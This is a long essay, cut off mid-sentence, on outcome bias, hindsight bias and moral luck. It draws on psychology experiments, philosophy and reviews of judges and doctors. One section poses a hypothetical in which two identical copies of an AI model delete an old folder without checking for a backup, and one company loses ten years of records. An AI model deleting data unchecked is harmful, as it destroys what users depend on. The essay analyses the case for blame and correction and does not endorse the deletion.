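Mediation analysis cannot prove that the steps happen in this order. The experimenter randomly assigns who reads about a death, but not how negligent people think the mother was. Someone angered by the death might rate both her negligence and her blame higher. Someone else might blame her first and then call her negligent to justify it. Either would produce the correlation that the analysis relies on. A direct effect could also exist even though it was not significant, since 169 people are too few to rule out a small one.

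Another concern is that people in the flood experiment rated likelihood and negligence before blame, which may have encouraged them to base their blame on those earlier ratings. But Kneer and Machery asked the moral questions first and found similar paths, so question order is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Judging the lucky and the unlucky together

Kneer and Machery also tested whether people would stand by these differences when they could see both endings. They gave each version of the bath story to a separate group, 196 people in all, and gave both versions to another 95 people:

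| Judgment | Effect in separate groups (d) | Effect when people saw both (d) | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Impermissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When they asked another 89 people directly, 87% agreed that the two mothers were equally blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment. Results were similar for a second story, in which a toymaker buys paint from a company that has had problems with lead and doesn't test the paint. Either three children die or nobody is harmed. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% gave the two toymakers equal blame and 55% gave them equal punishment.

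In their second experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people two farmers side by side, one whose lodgings flooded and one whose did not. The effect of the outcome (d) fell from 0.70 to 0.49 for blame and from 1.18 to 0.63 for punishment, although d values from the two designs are not strictly comparable. About 80% of participants rated the farmers as equally negligent, more than 60% blamed them equally, and 49% punished them equally.

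Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that when separate groups judge the cases, the result's effects on judgments of likelihood and negligence are errors, because most people judge the cases alike once they can compare them. They say the same of blame, more tentatively. The difference in punishment remains when people compare the cases, so they think results are part of what people mean by deserved punishment. Whether results *ought* to matter is a separate, philosophical question.

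*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) helps to show a weakness in the argument from side-by-side judgments. A person who sees both endings has more information than a person who sees one. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly risk of a flood is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, so her estimate is 30%. By Bayes' rule, she should raise it to 43% if she learns that a flood came and lower it to 24% if she learns that none did. But if she reads about two farms with the same risk, and only one floods, she should put the risk at 39% for both. Perfectly rational readers would therefore also give different answers when each sees only one ending, and equal answers when they see both.

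This argument supports changing the estimated risk better than it supports changing the blame. Kneer and Machery point out that negligence depends on the risk as it looked beforehand, and in the flood story nobody saw the downpour coming. The danger counts against Ms. Russel only if she could have known of it, as with Sanchirico's exploding microwave oven.

The chain does not fully explain the side-by-side results. People rated the farmers as almost equally negligent, but the outcome still had a medium-sized effect on blame. Some people apparently blamed the unlucky farmer more without thinking she had been more careless.

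### Carelessness that does harm

Most of these stories leave out how careful the person was, so readers may make their own assumptions about it. To test this, Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, told 343 people about Cynthia, who drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. The pile hides either some sticks or two children, who die. Some participants learned nothing about how careful Cynthia had been, while others read a version in which she was non-negligent, negligent or reckless.

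When the story did not mention how careful she was, people blamed her about as much as when it described her as negligent. They seem to have assumed that she was careless.

The deaths raised punishment by 5.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and 4.54 of those points were a direct effect. They raised blame by only 0.94 points, of which 0.78 were an indirect effect through negligence. Jail sentences depended on both Cynthia's carelessness and the outcome. When she was negligent or reckless and the children died, 71 of 89 participants wanted her jailed for at least a few weeks, compared with 4 of 84 when she was just as careless but hit only sticks.

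Nobes and Martin write that people punish severely "when, and only when" an agent is negligent and the outcome is bad. The "only" is a little too strong, because 14 of 41 participants would have jailed Cynthia for the deaths even when the story described her as not negligent. Some of them may not have believed that description.

The size of the direct effect depends on how different the outcomes are. The 2023 paper by Nobes and colleagues uses an older story about Peter Garmess, who hears noises upstairs while his family is away, takes a gun or a baseball bat, and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom. The man is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend. In the first experiment, with 300 people, killing the boyfriend added 2.00 points of punishment, but judgments of negligence accounted for 1.66 of those points, and the direct effect was not significant. Both endings in that experiment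 involved a death. In the second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar escaped unharmed, and a little over half of the effect on punishment was direct.

Nobes and colleagues suggest that people have an urge to punish harm because punishment discourages its repetition, even if they are not thinking about deterrence when they punish. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

### Whether people blame first and find reasons later

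The psychologist Mark Alicke and others have proposed the reverse order, in which a bad result makes people want to condemn someone, and they then adjust their opinion of the person's carelessness to fit. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Alicke's studies, in which a driver has an accident while speeding home. People attributed worse states of mind to him, such as recklessness, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. The accident was the same in both cases, so their dislike of him seems to have influenced their judgment of his state of mind.

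Nobes and colleagues tried to separate the two accounts by varying negligence. In some versions of their second experiment, Garmess carries no weapon and only calls out, which startles the visitor, who falls down the stairs. In these versions, ratings of blame, wrongness and punishment were not significantly higher when the boyfriend died than when the burglar ran off unhurt. All three were significantly higher when Garmess had a gun or a bat. If people blamed whoever caused a bad result, they should have blamed him more for the death even when he was unarmed.

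So carelessness can change how much people blame, and without it the result seems to matter little. But the comparison for the unarmed Garmess involved only about 80 people and could easily have missed a small effect. An earlier study by Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis did find a slight effect. Changing the weapon also doesn't show what happens when only the victim changes. People could still react to the boyfriend's death by assigning blame first and then raising their negligence ratings. Nobes and colleagues accept that blame and judgments of negligence may influence each other.

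### Blame for the conduct or for the harm

Researchers agree that punishment depends on results, but they disagree about whether blame does. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, argues that people judge through two processes at once. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the person believed and wanted. In his account, judgments of wrongness depend on the second process alone, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both.

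In one of his stories, Jenny welds metal that her partner is holding. She either does or does not expect to burn the partner's hand, does or does not want to, and does or does not burn it. With eight stories of this kind and 160 people answering each question, Cushman calculated how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained:

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
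|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Even judgments of blame depended more than twice as much on belief as on harm. But harm affected blame much as it affected punishment, whereas in the bath story its effect on blame was like its effect on judgments of wrongness.

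One of Cushman's results suggests that people sometimes punish an attempted murder less when the intended victim dies from an unrelated cause. In his story, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that they will kill him. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies from an allergy to hazelnuts already in the salad. In the first sample, 34.5% of people wanted no prison time for the runner when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when he lived. In a repeat, the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman's explanation is that the death makes people look for its cause, and those who trace it to the hazelnuts may not go on to consider the attempted murder. However, he used only one pair of stories, and the printed version with the death mistakenly says that the runner had the hazelnut allergy, which could have confused participants if they read the same text.

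Nobes and colleagues object that Cushman did not measure negligence. Readers may have thought that Jenny should have checked the risk or asked her partner to wear gloves, and a burn could make that failure seem worse. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because readers who thought Jenny more careless should also have judged her action more wrong, and the harm hardly affected how wrong they judged it.

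Their second explanation, the wording of the question, fits better. Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserved, without saying for what. Kneer and Skoczeń asked how blameworthy Ms. Russel was *for not installing the flood protection*. A drunk driver who gets home safely is blameworthy for driving drunk, but there is no injury to blame him for. Someone answering Cushman's question may be thinking of the injury, while Kneer and Skoczeń's wording directs people to the conduct.

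Cushman considered a related problem, that people might use "blame" to mean only "cause", as when they blame rain for a cancelled picnic. He argued that the question about punishment can't be read this way and gave similar results. His argument is weaker now that several later studies have found that punishment depends on the harm while blame mostly does not.

None of these experiments had people answer both questions about the same story, which would be the obvious way to test whether the wording explains the disagreement. If it does, a hospital board that asks how much blame a physician deserves may get answers that reflect the patient's death, even if it wanted to know about the decision to operate.

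## Moral luck: should results change blame, and can they for an AI?

Experiments show how people assign blame, but a hospital board also has to decide how much it should blame a physician whose patient died. Philosophers discuss that question as "moral luck." Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams set out the modern version in two papers in the 1970s, and Williams later wrote that he had expected the term to sound like a contradiction.

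### Two drivers with bad brakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) describes two otherwise conscientious people who forget to have their brakes checked. Call them Erin and Frank, and suppose that their brakes fail at the same speed on similar streets. A child is in the path of Erin's car and dies. Nobody is in the path of Frank's. Each of these claims is plausible, but they can't all be true:

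1. How much people are to blame depends only on what they control.
2. Erin and Frank differ only in whether a child was in the way, which neither of them controlled.
3. Erin is more to blame than Frank.

Philosophers call the first claim the Control Principle. It explains why you stop blaming a woman who stepped on your toes once you learn that someone pushed her. It also works sensibly for careful drivers. If Erin and Frank had both checked their brakes and obeyed every rule, and a child had run out too late for Erin to stop, most people would pity her without blaming her. The puzzle becomes hard when both drivers have done something wrong.

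Erin's case is an example of *resultant moral luck*, the apparent dependence of a person's blameworthiness on results outside that person's control. Nagel thought that luck affects much more than results, including a person's circumstances and character. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a harmless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929, and a coward did not choose the genes and upbringing that made him one. Nagel wrote that if blame has to exclude every kind of luck, the area left for moral judgment seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". If we use the Control Principle to defend Erin, we may therefore have to excuse everyone for everything.

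### If the death only reveals a fault

Anyone who thinks Erin and Frank are equally to blame has to explain why they seem not to be. One explanation is that results are usually evidence of what a person intended or did. An attacker who succeeds is more likely to have been fully committed to his plan, and a driver who kills someone is more likely to have been speeding. On this view, the death is only a clue to how careless Erin was, as a patient's death can be in Alice's case, and people who knew that Erin and Frank had been equally careless would no longer want to judge them differently.

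Even when the facts are unclear, a result may be poor grounds for punishment. David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), accepts that a successful attempt at murder is somewhat more likely to have been wholehearted than a failed one. But if older attackers were also more wholehearted on average, and age were better evidence than success, courts still could not justly give them longer sentences. If courts want to punish wholeheartedness, they should look at all the evidence for it.

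### If the death changes what Erin owes

Other philosophers accept that the death matters in its own right, but deny that it makes Erin more blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. In his view, Erin is responsible for more things than Frank, including a death, but she is blameworthy to the same degree.

David Enoch supports this kind of view by comparing moral judgment with judgments of rationality. When a basketball coach picks a player to take the last shot of a tied game, we can judge how good the coach's choice was, given her circumstances, without knowing whether the ball went in. Enoch argues that we can judge moral choices the same way. He adds that the quality of a choice predicts someone's future behaviour better than a single result does.

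The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a newer argument by Matt Talbert. Two assassins shoot a victim, who dies. In one version either bullet would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first version or the second. But switching theories shouldn't change how much you blame the assassins. Talbert infers that how much each contributed doesn't affect how blameworthy they are, and that the death therefore doesn't either. The second inference is open to doubt, because causing a death could affect blame even if the size of one's contribution doesn't.

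Even if Erin is no more blameworthy than Frank, it may still be right for her to feel worse and do more. In Williams's example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and may want to do something for the family. Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires. People may easily confuse the sense that Erin owes more with the belief that she is more blameworthy.

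Michael Moore objects that if Erin is right to blame herself more, there is no good reason to deny that she is more to blame. But the lorry driver's regret seems appropriate even though he is not at fault, so at least some of what Erin feels could be a response to the death rather than a measure of her guilt. Another critic, Darren Domsky, replies that people also judge Erin to be more blameworthy, besides wanting her to feel worse. Experiments can test his claim because it is about what people think.

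### Punishment as a lottery

Lewis looks for a way to defend harsher punishment after a bad result without saying that the result makes anyone guiltier. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy. They are equally wicked and equally dangerous, but Dee hits and Dum misses. A court sentences Dee to death and Dum to a short time in prison. Lewis argues that this practice amounts to a lottery, which he shows by changing an openly random punishment one step at a time:

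1. Everyone guilty of attempted murder draws a straw. A short straw means death and a long one means freedom. An attacker who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret unless the court convicts.
3. The official announces the result at once.
4. Attackers with long straws now go to prison for a short time, so that people still take their trials seriously.
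5. The official re-enacts the crime instead of drawing straws, and the attacker dies if the stand-in victim dies.
6. The original crime takes the place of the re-enactment, so the attacker dies if his own victim died.

The sixth system is the one that sentenced Dee and Dum. Lewis claims that no step makes the system more or less just, so the existing practice is just only if the lottery is. A defender of the lottery can argue that it exposes everyone who imposed the same risk to the same risk in return. The objection is that equally guilty people end up with very different fates. Lewis thinks the defender is winning this argument but that "truth and justice" are somehow on the other side. He suspects the practice is unjust and admits he can't explain why.

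In this system, the victim's death is both the main harm Dee did and the result that makes him lose the lottery. Lewis thinks this double role leads people to believe that Dee is guiltier. He also points out that if the risk to the victim were exactly 50%, the lottery could be just as fair in reverse, executing the attackers whose victims *lived*. Most people would presumably be outraged, which suggests that they don't see the victim's death as merely a way to draw lots.

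### If the death makes Erin more blameworthy

People resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and they feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves. Moore argues that the best explanation for these reactions is that causing harm really does make people more blameworthy. He also thinks the Control Principle relies on an unusual idea of control. In the ordinary sense, a gunman who hits his target was in control of what he did, even though a sudden gale that he couldn't have stopped might have deflected the bullet.

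Michael Otsuka instead proposes that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid blame altogether. Erin could have avoided it by having her brakes checked. Because she didn't, on his view the amount of blame she deserves can depend on how the risk turned out. This explains why causing a death makes a careless driver more blameworthy but doesn't make a careful driver blameworthy at all. A critic could use Zimmerman's distinction to reply that taking a risk may make Erin answerable for whatever follows, including a death, without making her more blameworthy than Frank.

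Robert Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017) describes three people who have the same plan to commit a murder and one chance each. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman says that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although the only difference between them is an allergy. He argues that if luck can affect blameworthiness in that case, it can also make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

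The argument challenges anyone who accepts that luck in circumstances affects blame but denies that luck in results does. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a person could say that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally to blame. Luck in circumstances seems to matter more clearly for the collaborator and the man whose employer sent him to Argentina. However, those two made different choices and lived very different lives, while Off-Target and Bulls-Eye did the same thing. Hartman's analogy with luck in results is therefore weakest for the pair that best supports his starting point.

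Eduardo Rivera-López suggests accepting moral luck only where blame would be impossible without it. Luck affects everyone's upbringing and circumstances, so excluding it there would rule out all blame, but people could still blame each other without counting results. Hartman replies that this reasoning is circular. The proposal needs further defence, but it offers a way to excuse Erin from the extra blame without excusing everyone for everything.

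### Whether experiments dissolve the puzzle

The puzzle depends on people finding it plausible that Erin is more to blame. Kneer and Machery argue that people don't find this plausible, since most blame the two agents equally when judging them together. They argue that a puzzle about comparing two agents should rest on what people say when they compare them.

Kneer and Machery compare the harsher judgments people make about a single case to misreading the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". It sounds ungrammatical until you see that it means the horse that was raced past the barn fell. They argue that people who see only the unlucky agent make a similar mistake and would correct it on reflection. Kneer and Machery don't find the remaining difference in punishment puzzling, because punishment can serve purposes such as deterrence. Berman's *Blameworthiness, Desert, and Luck* (2023)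 similarly challenges the assumption that a result must affect blameworthiness and deserved punishment equally or not at all.

A defender of the puzzle can accept all the data. Side-by-side comparisons mostly reveal the principles that people hold on reflection, and Nagel already thought the Control Principle was attractive in that way. His puzzle was also about whom people resent and forgive in practice, and what they feel guilty about. Someone can sincerely say that luck doesn't affect blame and still treat people like Erin more harshly, just as someone can sincerely reject a prejudice and keep acting on it for years. Kneer and Machery themselves note that people outside the laboratory rarely compare what happened with what might have happened.

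This reply still leaves a puzzle, but a less troubling one. If most people reject the claim that Erin is more to blame, their moral principles may be consistent, and the conflict is between those principles and their habits. That conflict is a reason to change the habits, but it doesn't threaten the idea of morality, whereas Nagel's original problem was supposed to.

The experiments also can't show who is right. Hartman's argument is an analogy, and it doesn't fail just because most people reject its conclusion. Kneer and Machery didn't test luck in circumstances or character, which Nagel's argument mostly relies on.

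### Two copies of one model

A language model is stored as numbers, so developers can copy it exactly. Suppose two companies run copies of the same model, and each copy receives the same list of files and the same request to free up space on a server. Both copies delete an old folder without checking for a backup. The first company has a backup. The second company's backup failed minutes earlier because of a fault nobody could have known about, so the company loses ten years of customer records.

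Engineers can verify that two copies of an AI are identical, whereas nobody can verify that Erin and Frank were equally careless in every respect. The loss therefore can't be evidence of a fault in the second copy that the first lacks. Reviewers could still disagree about what follows, because some might be asking whether the AI is to blame, and others whether its developer or operator is, whether the deletion was acceptable, or what needs correcting.

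Demirtas (2023) argues in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* that current AI is not to blame, because it is far from being conscious or having the kind of agency that adults have. Learning and acting on its own isn't enough, since animals and children do that too. Another argument is that a model whose developers chose its goals may have an excuse, just as a person seems to have one if someone else secretly implanted their beliefs and desires. This excuse would be weaker for a future AI whose developers shaped only its general tendencies, much as parents do with a child.

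Some philosophers are more open to blaming machines. Demirtas cites a 2022 argument by Sars that people could design a future AI that it would be right to hold responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about responsibility for AI to an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, a machine can be responsible only if it could make sense to resent it. People sometimes do blame machines, but that doesn't show that the blame makes sense. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, worry that blaming machines could let the humans responsible off too lightly.

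If the copies can't be blameworthy, the lost records can't increase their blame. If a future AI could be blameworthy, anyone who accepts resultant moral luck might have to blame the second copy more, even though every number in the two copies is the same. Hartman's supporters may accept this, since they already say the same about people with identical plans. But the copies may not be separate agents. If the agent is the model, it made the same choice in two places, and there is no luckier agent to compare it with.

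**Is the developer or operator to blame?** Demirtas imagines a soldier who deploys an armed drone without making sure that it has passed its inspections. The drone mistakes a civilian for a threat and kills him. Demirtas argues that the soldier is to blame for deploying the drone, and would be equally to blame if the civilian had lived, but that nobody is to blame for the death itself. Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when an AI causes harm for which no one is responsible. Demirtas considers this gap harmless, and no different from the one that exists when a soldier shoots an arrow. The soldier can still deserve punishment and owe the family amends, just as you may have to pay for damage your pet does even if you did nothing wrong.

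Demirtas argues that results don't affect blame. If all results did, you would be to blame for flicking a light switch that, unknown to you, started a torture machine next door. So the only results that could matter are those you expected or should have expected, and Demirtas concludes that only the expectation matters. But one could also require both, as Otsuka might: a risk that the person should have foreseen, and the harm itself. Demirtas says that this merely insists on the point in dispute. That may be so, but the light switch example doesn't refute this view, because you couldn't have foreseen the torture.

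*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not create a responsibility gap, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead. But some accidents may be nobody's fault. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian through bad luck, in an accident that doesn't reflect badly on anyone's character or judgment.

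In the case of the deleted folder, the developer made a single decision to release the model, so the difference between the two copies can't make the developer more or less to blame. Moral luck comes in when we compare this developer with another that also let its model delete files unsupervised, but whose model never encountered a failed backup. These two developers are more like Erin and Frank. If allowing unsupervised deletion was careless, they were equally careless, but only the first has customers to compensate.

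**Was the deletion acceptable?** Both copies had the same information and did the same thing, so they should get the same verdict. If skipping the check was unacceptable, it was also unacceptable at the first company, where nobody noticed. The verdicts would differ only under a strict form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their actual effects. Defenders of resultant moral luck can agree that the outputs were equally careless, because their claim is about how much blame an agent deserves.

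Both copies of the model need the same correction, whether or not anyone is to blame. Suppose 200 companies each run a copy that deletes one folder a month, and each time there is an independent 5% chance that the backup has failed. About ten companies will lose data in the first month. Correcting only their copies would leave 190 unchanged, and the expected number of losses in the next month would fall only from 10 to 9.5.

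The same holds if the copies behave differently by chance. Many models choose their words partly at random, so one copy might delete the folder while the other first asks about a backup. If each would skip the check in three runs out of ten, both have the same fault, even though only one did something unacceptable this time. They would need different corrections only if they were no longer identical, for example because one company had trained its copy further.

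## Hindsight in courts, hospitals and accident investigations

Judges, medical reviewers and accident investigators have training that most participants in psychology experiments lack, and they often work under rules that require them to judge a decision by what the decision maker could have known at the time. But they usually review a decision only after something has gone wrong, so they nearly always know the outcome. Several experiments test whether training and rules offset the effect of knowing it.

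### A flood in Duluth

American courts often describe negligence with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. Jurors have to estimate P ex ante, even though the accident has already happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski (*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995) tested this on 76 Stanford undergraduates with a half-hour recording and slides. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch it through the winter, when no boats use the river. If ice or debris jammed under the bridge, the operator could raise it and prevent a flood costing $1 million. Under Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of such a flood is above 10%.

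One group of students heard evidence presented to a planning committee that was deciding whether the city should hire a bridge operator. A second group heard nearly identical evidence in a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a barge had broken loose and jammed under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. In the first group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57.7% of the second group found the city liable for not doing so. In a third group, which heard the trial and a warning from the judge about hindsight, 56% found the city liable.

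The evidence in the recording suggests that the first group was closer to the truth. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years. Even if each of those years had brought a flood, the yearly chance would have been about 8%, below the threshold. But old records can't show how much ice a new bridge will trap, so a student could reasonably have chosen a higher estimate.

Some of the gap may come from the setting, because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, is about blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the rule that the plaintiff has to prove the case, a rule that might have made the jurors more lenient. They concede that students may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match it. Those who found the city liable put the yearly risk at 17.8% on average, hardly more than the 15.9% given by students who wanted to hire the operator.

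### Jurors and judges on the same case

Susan and Gary LaBine found a similar pattern in 1996 among 297 local residents, who read about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. Some read that the patient became violent, some that he did not, and the rest read no ending. Those who read that he became violent thought the violence had been more foreseeable and the therapist's actions less reasonable, and they were more likely to call the therapist negligent.

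Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a railway with a hazardous stretch of track. One group said whether the company should obey an order to stop running trains there. Another learned that an accident had happened and said whether the company should pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant for reckless conduct. Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, compare the citizens' answers with those of trial judges:

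| | Against the railway before an accident | Against the railway after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 33% | 67% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% |

The judges' figure rose by 10 points and the citizens' by 34. Part of the difference is because fewer judges were close to condemning the railway in the first place. If we again assume a fixed threshold and bell-curve estimates, the judges' figures correspond to a shift of 0.36 standard deviations and the citizens' to 0.88. The judges' shift was therefore less than half the citizens', but about average for studies of hindsight bias.

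The true gap may be wider, because a company can be wrong to keep running trains without being reckless. The citizens gave similar answers whether the accident caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage. Hedden applies his argument about unrecorded evidence to this case and the therapists'.

The legal scholar Richard Lempert objected that nobody in the railway study deliberated as a jury would. Hastie and Viscusi agree that this is a reason for caution, but they cite research suggesting that discussion rarely removes a strong bias that the members of a group share. Kamin and Rachlinski add that most lawsuits settle before trial, so lawyers and their clients often decide what a case is worth without any jury.

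### When judges resist the ending

Experiments on judges have given mixed results. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich told 165 judges about a prisoner whom a trial court had penalised for repeating a claim he knew would fail. Each judge also read that an appeal court had either upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a milder one, and then said which of these three rulings had been most likely. The ruling they had read about was the choice of 81.5% of judges in the "upheld" group, 51.9% in the "cancelled" group and 38.6% in the "milder penalty" group. If knowing the ruling had made no difference, these figures should have added up to about 100%, but they add up to 172%. Some of the excess may be legitimate, since an appeal court's ruling is evidence about the law.

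The same researchers gave judges another problem, which has a correct answer. A barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and 90% of those barrels break loose, compared with 1% of the others. The chance that carelessness caused the accident is

0.001 × 0.90 / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.3%.

About 40% of the judges chose the right range for the chance of carelessness, 0 to 25%, but roughly as many put it above 75%, treating the accident as far stronger evidence of carelessness than it was. The judges as a group still did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem.

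Knowing what a search had found made no clear difference to judges' rulings in a case about the police. An officer smelled what he thought was burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. When he asked for a warrant, 23.9% of judges found enough evidence to justify a search. When he had already searched the boot without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, 27.7% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the detailed rules on searches make judges think more carefully. But disapproval of the search without a warrant could have hidden an effect of the discovery. It is also unclear whether judges should ignore the discovery, since Wittlin counts it as evidence of what the officer smelled.

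Detailed rules don't always protect judges from hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Those who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often than those who didn't. The judges' average age was 31, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges with decades of experience.

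### The director of a bankrupt company

*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) tested 1,729 professionals across two studies. Most were insolvency specialists, such as the lawyers and trustees who investigate failed companies, and only 73 described themselves as judges.

In the first study, 727 people read about a new chief executive's risky plan to rescue a company. The team excluded 94 who had read the case implausibly fast. About half of the rest learned that the company went bankrupt. They rated the plan 6.19 on a scale from 1 to 11, where higher is worse, while those who read no ending rated it 4.83. Those who knew about the bankruptcy also held the chief executive more legally responsible, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. But their average estimate of the chance of bankruptcy was only 3.6 percentage points higher,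 at 52.1% against 48.5%. Knowing the outcome affected opinions of the plan much more than estimates of the odds, which looks more like outcome bias than hindsight bias.

The second study had 1,002 participants, of whom the team kept 836, and added a version in which the plan saved the company. On a seven-point scale where higher is again worse, the plan scored 2.53 when it saved the company, 3.63 when no outcome was given and 4.46 when the company went bankrupt. Success therefore improved ratings of the plan at least as much as failure worsened them. The recent repeats of the bypass case did not allow this comparison.

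This time the bankruptcy made no difference to legal responsibility, which averaged 3.28 among people given no ending and 3.32 among those told of the bankruptcy. The group given no ending had read the full account of the bankruptcy as a hypothetical before answering, and Strohmaier and colleagues think this may explain the result. If so, imagining a failure in detail can make people judge as harshly as knowing about one. The team had also dropped a question about negligence that may have produced much of the earlier effect.

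In both studies, bankruptcy lowered the plan's rating more among people who believed strongly in free will, but there was no such pattern after a rescue. Strohmaier and colleagues infer that a wish to punish contributes to the bias, though the evidence is indirect because they measured belief in free will, not the wish to punish.

### Doctors reviewing doctors

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to review the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

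This is a large outcome effect, but Caplan and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of the drop was bias, because some of it may be fair inference. A summary of a real operation, unlike the bypass case, can leave out how quickly the anaesthetist noticed a problem, and permanent damage might suggest a slow response.

Diagnosis also looks easier to someone who already knows the answer. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes a 1988 study in which physicians and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses in real cases. Of those who didn't know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 50% of those who knew it but tried to answer as if they didn't.

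Later research on psychiatrists suggests that knowing the outcome may affect estimates of risk more than judgments of care. In an online survey, 235 American psychiatrists reviewed the release of a suicidal patient and of a potentially violent one. Those who learned that the first had killed himself and the second had killed someone else rated the risks higher, but they were not significantly more likely to call the care substandard.

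Members of a society for forensic psychiatry, who more often assess cases for courts, showed no significant hindsight effect even on risk. When they didn't know the outcome, they gave higher risk ratings than other psychiatrists, so their ratings may have had less room to rise. The survey was also small. The other psychiatrists tended to find more fault when they knew the outcome, but the survey would have needed almost three times as many of them for that difference to be significant.

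### Why real verdicts are harder to assess

Experiments can compare people who know the outcome with people who don't, but a real trial has no such comparison group. Peters cites *Davis v. Lhim*, in which a psychiatric patient shot his mother dead. The only record of a threat to her was a two-year-old emergency room note that mentioned he kept threatening her for money. The court held that she was a foreseeable victim. The LaBines suspect that hindsight influenced the ruling, and they may be right, but we can't tell from the ruling alone what the judges would have thought of the note if she had lived.

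Peters argues that real trials may weaken hindsight bias because more is at stake, the evidence is richer and jurors must discuss it. He also shares Sanchirico's worry that removing hindsight bias alone could make verdicts less accurate, because other errors, such as jurors' distrust of people who sue, may favour defendants. But Peters doesn't show that the errors cancel out.

When Peters wrote, no one had tested whether people estimate danger more accurately before an accident or after it. People who haven't seen a flood may underestimate the danger. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that even if they do, a court that used an estimate made after the accident would hold defendants to a standard that had not seemed reasonable to anyone beforehand.

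Kamin and Rachlinski expect biased verdicts to make people spend too much on safety, but a very strong bias may not have that effect. Suppose the true chance of a flood in Duluth is 5% a year and juries always find the city liable when one happens. Without an operator, the city can expect to pay 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 a year in damages. An operator would cost $100,000, so the city has no financial reason to hire one. As Peters notes, the law would then work much like strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

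### Warnings that stand out afterwards

Accident investigators want to prevent the next accident, so they have to ask why a decision made sense to the people who made it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that knowing the outcome makes this harder. Investigators pick out remarks and readings from hours or months of ordinary work and arrange them into a path that leads to the accident. The people doing the work saw no such path, because those remarks and readings were mixed with many others.

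In the Duluth recording, a city memo recommends that officials consider an operator and warns of flooding. After the flood it looks damning. But the memo also warned about car accidents and boat collisions, and if two boats had collided, a lawyer could have quoted that part instead. Imagine a longer memo that lists ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage in a given year. The chance that at least one of them happens is

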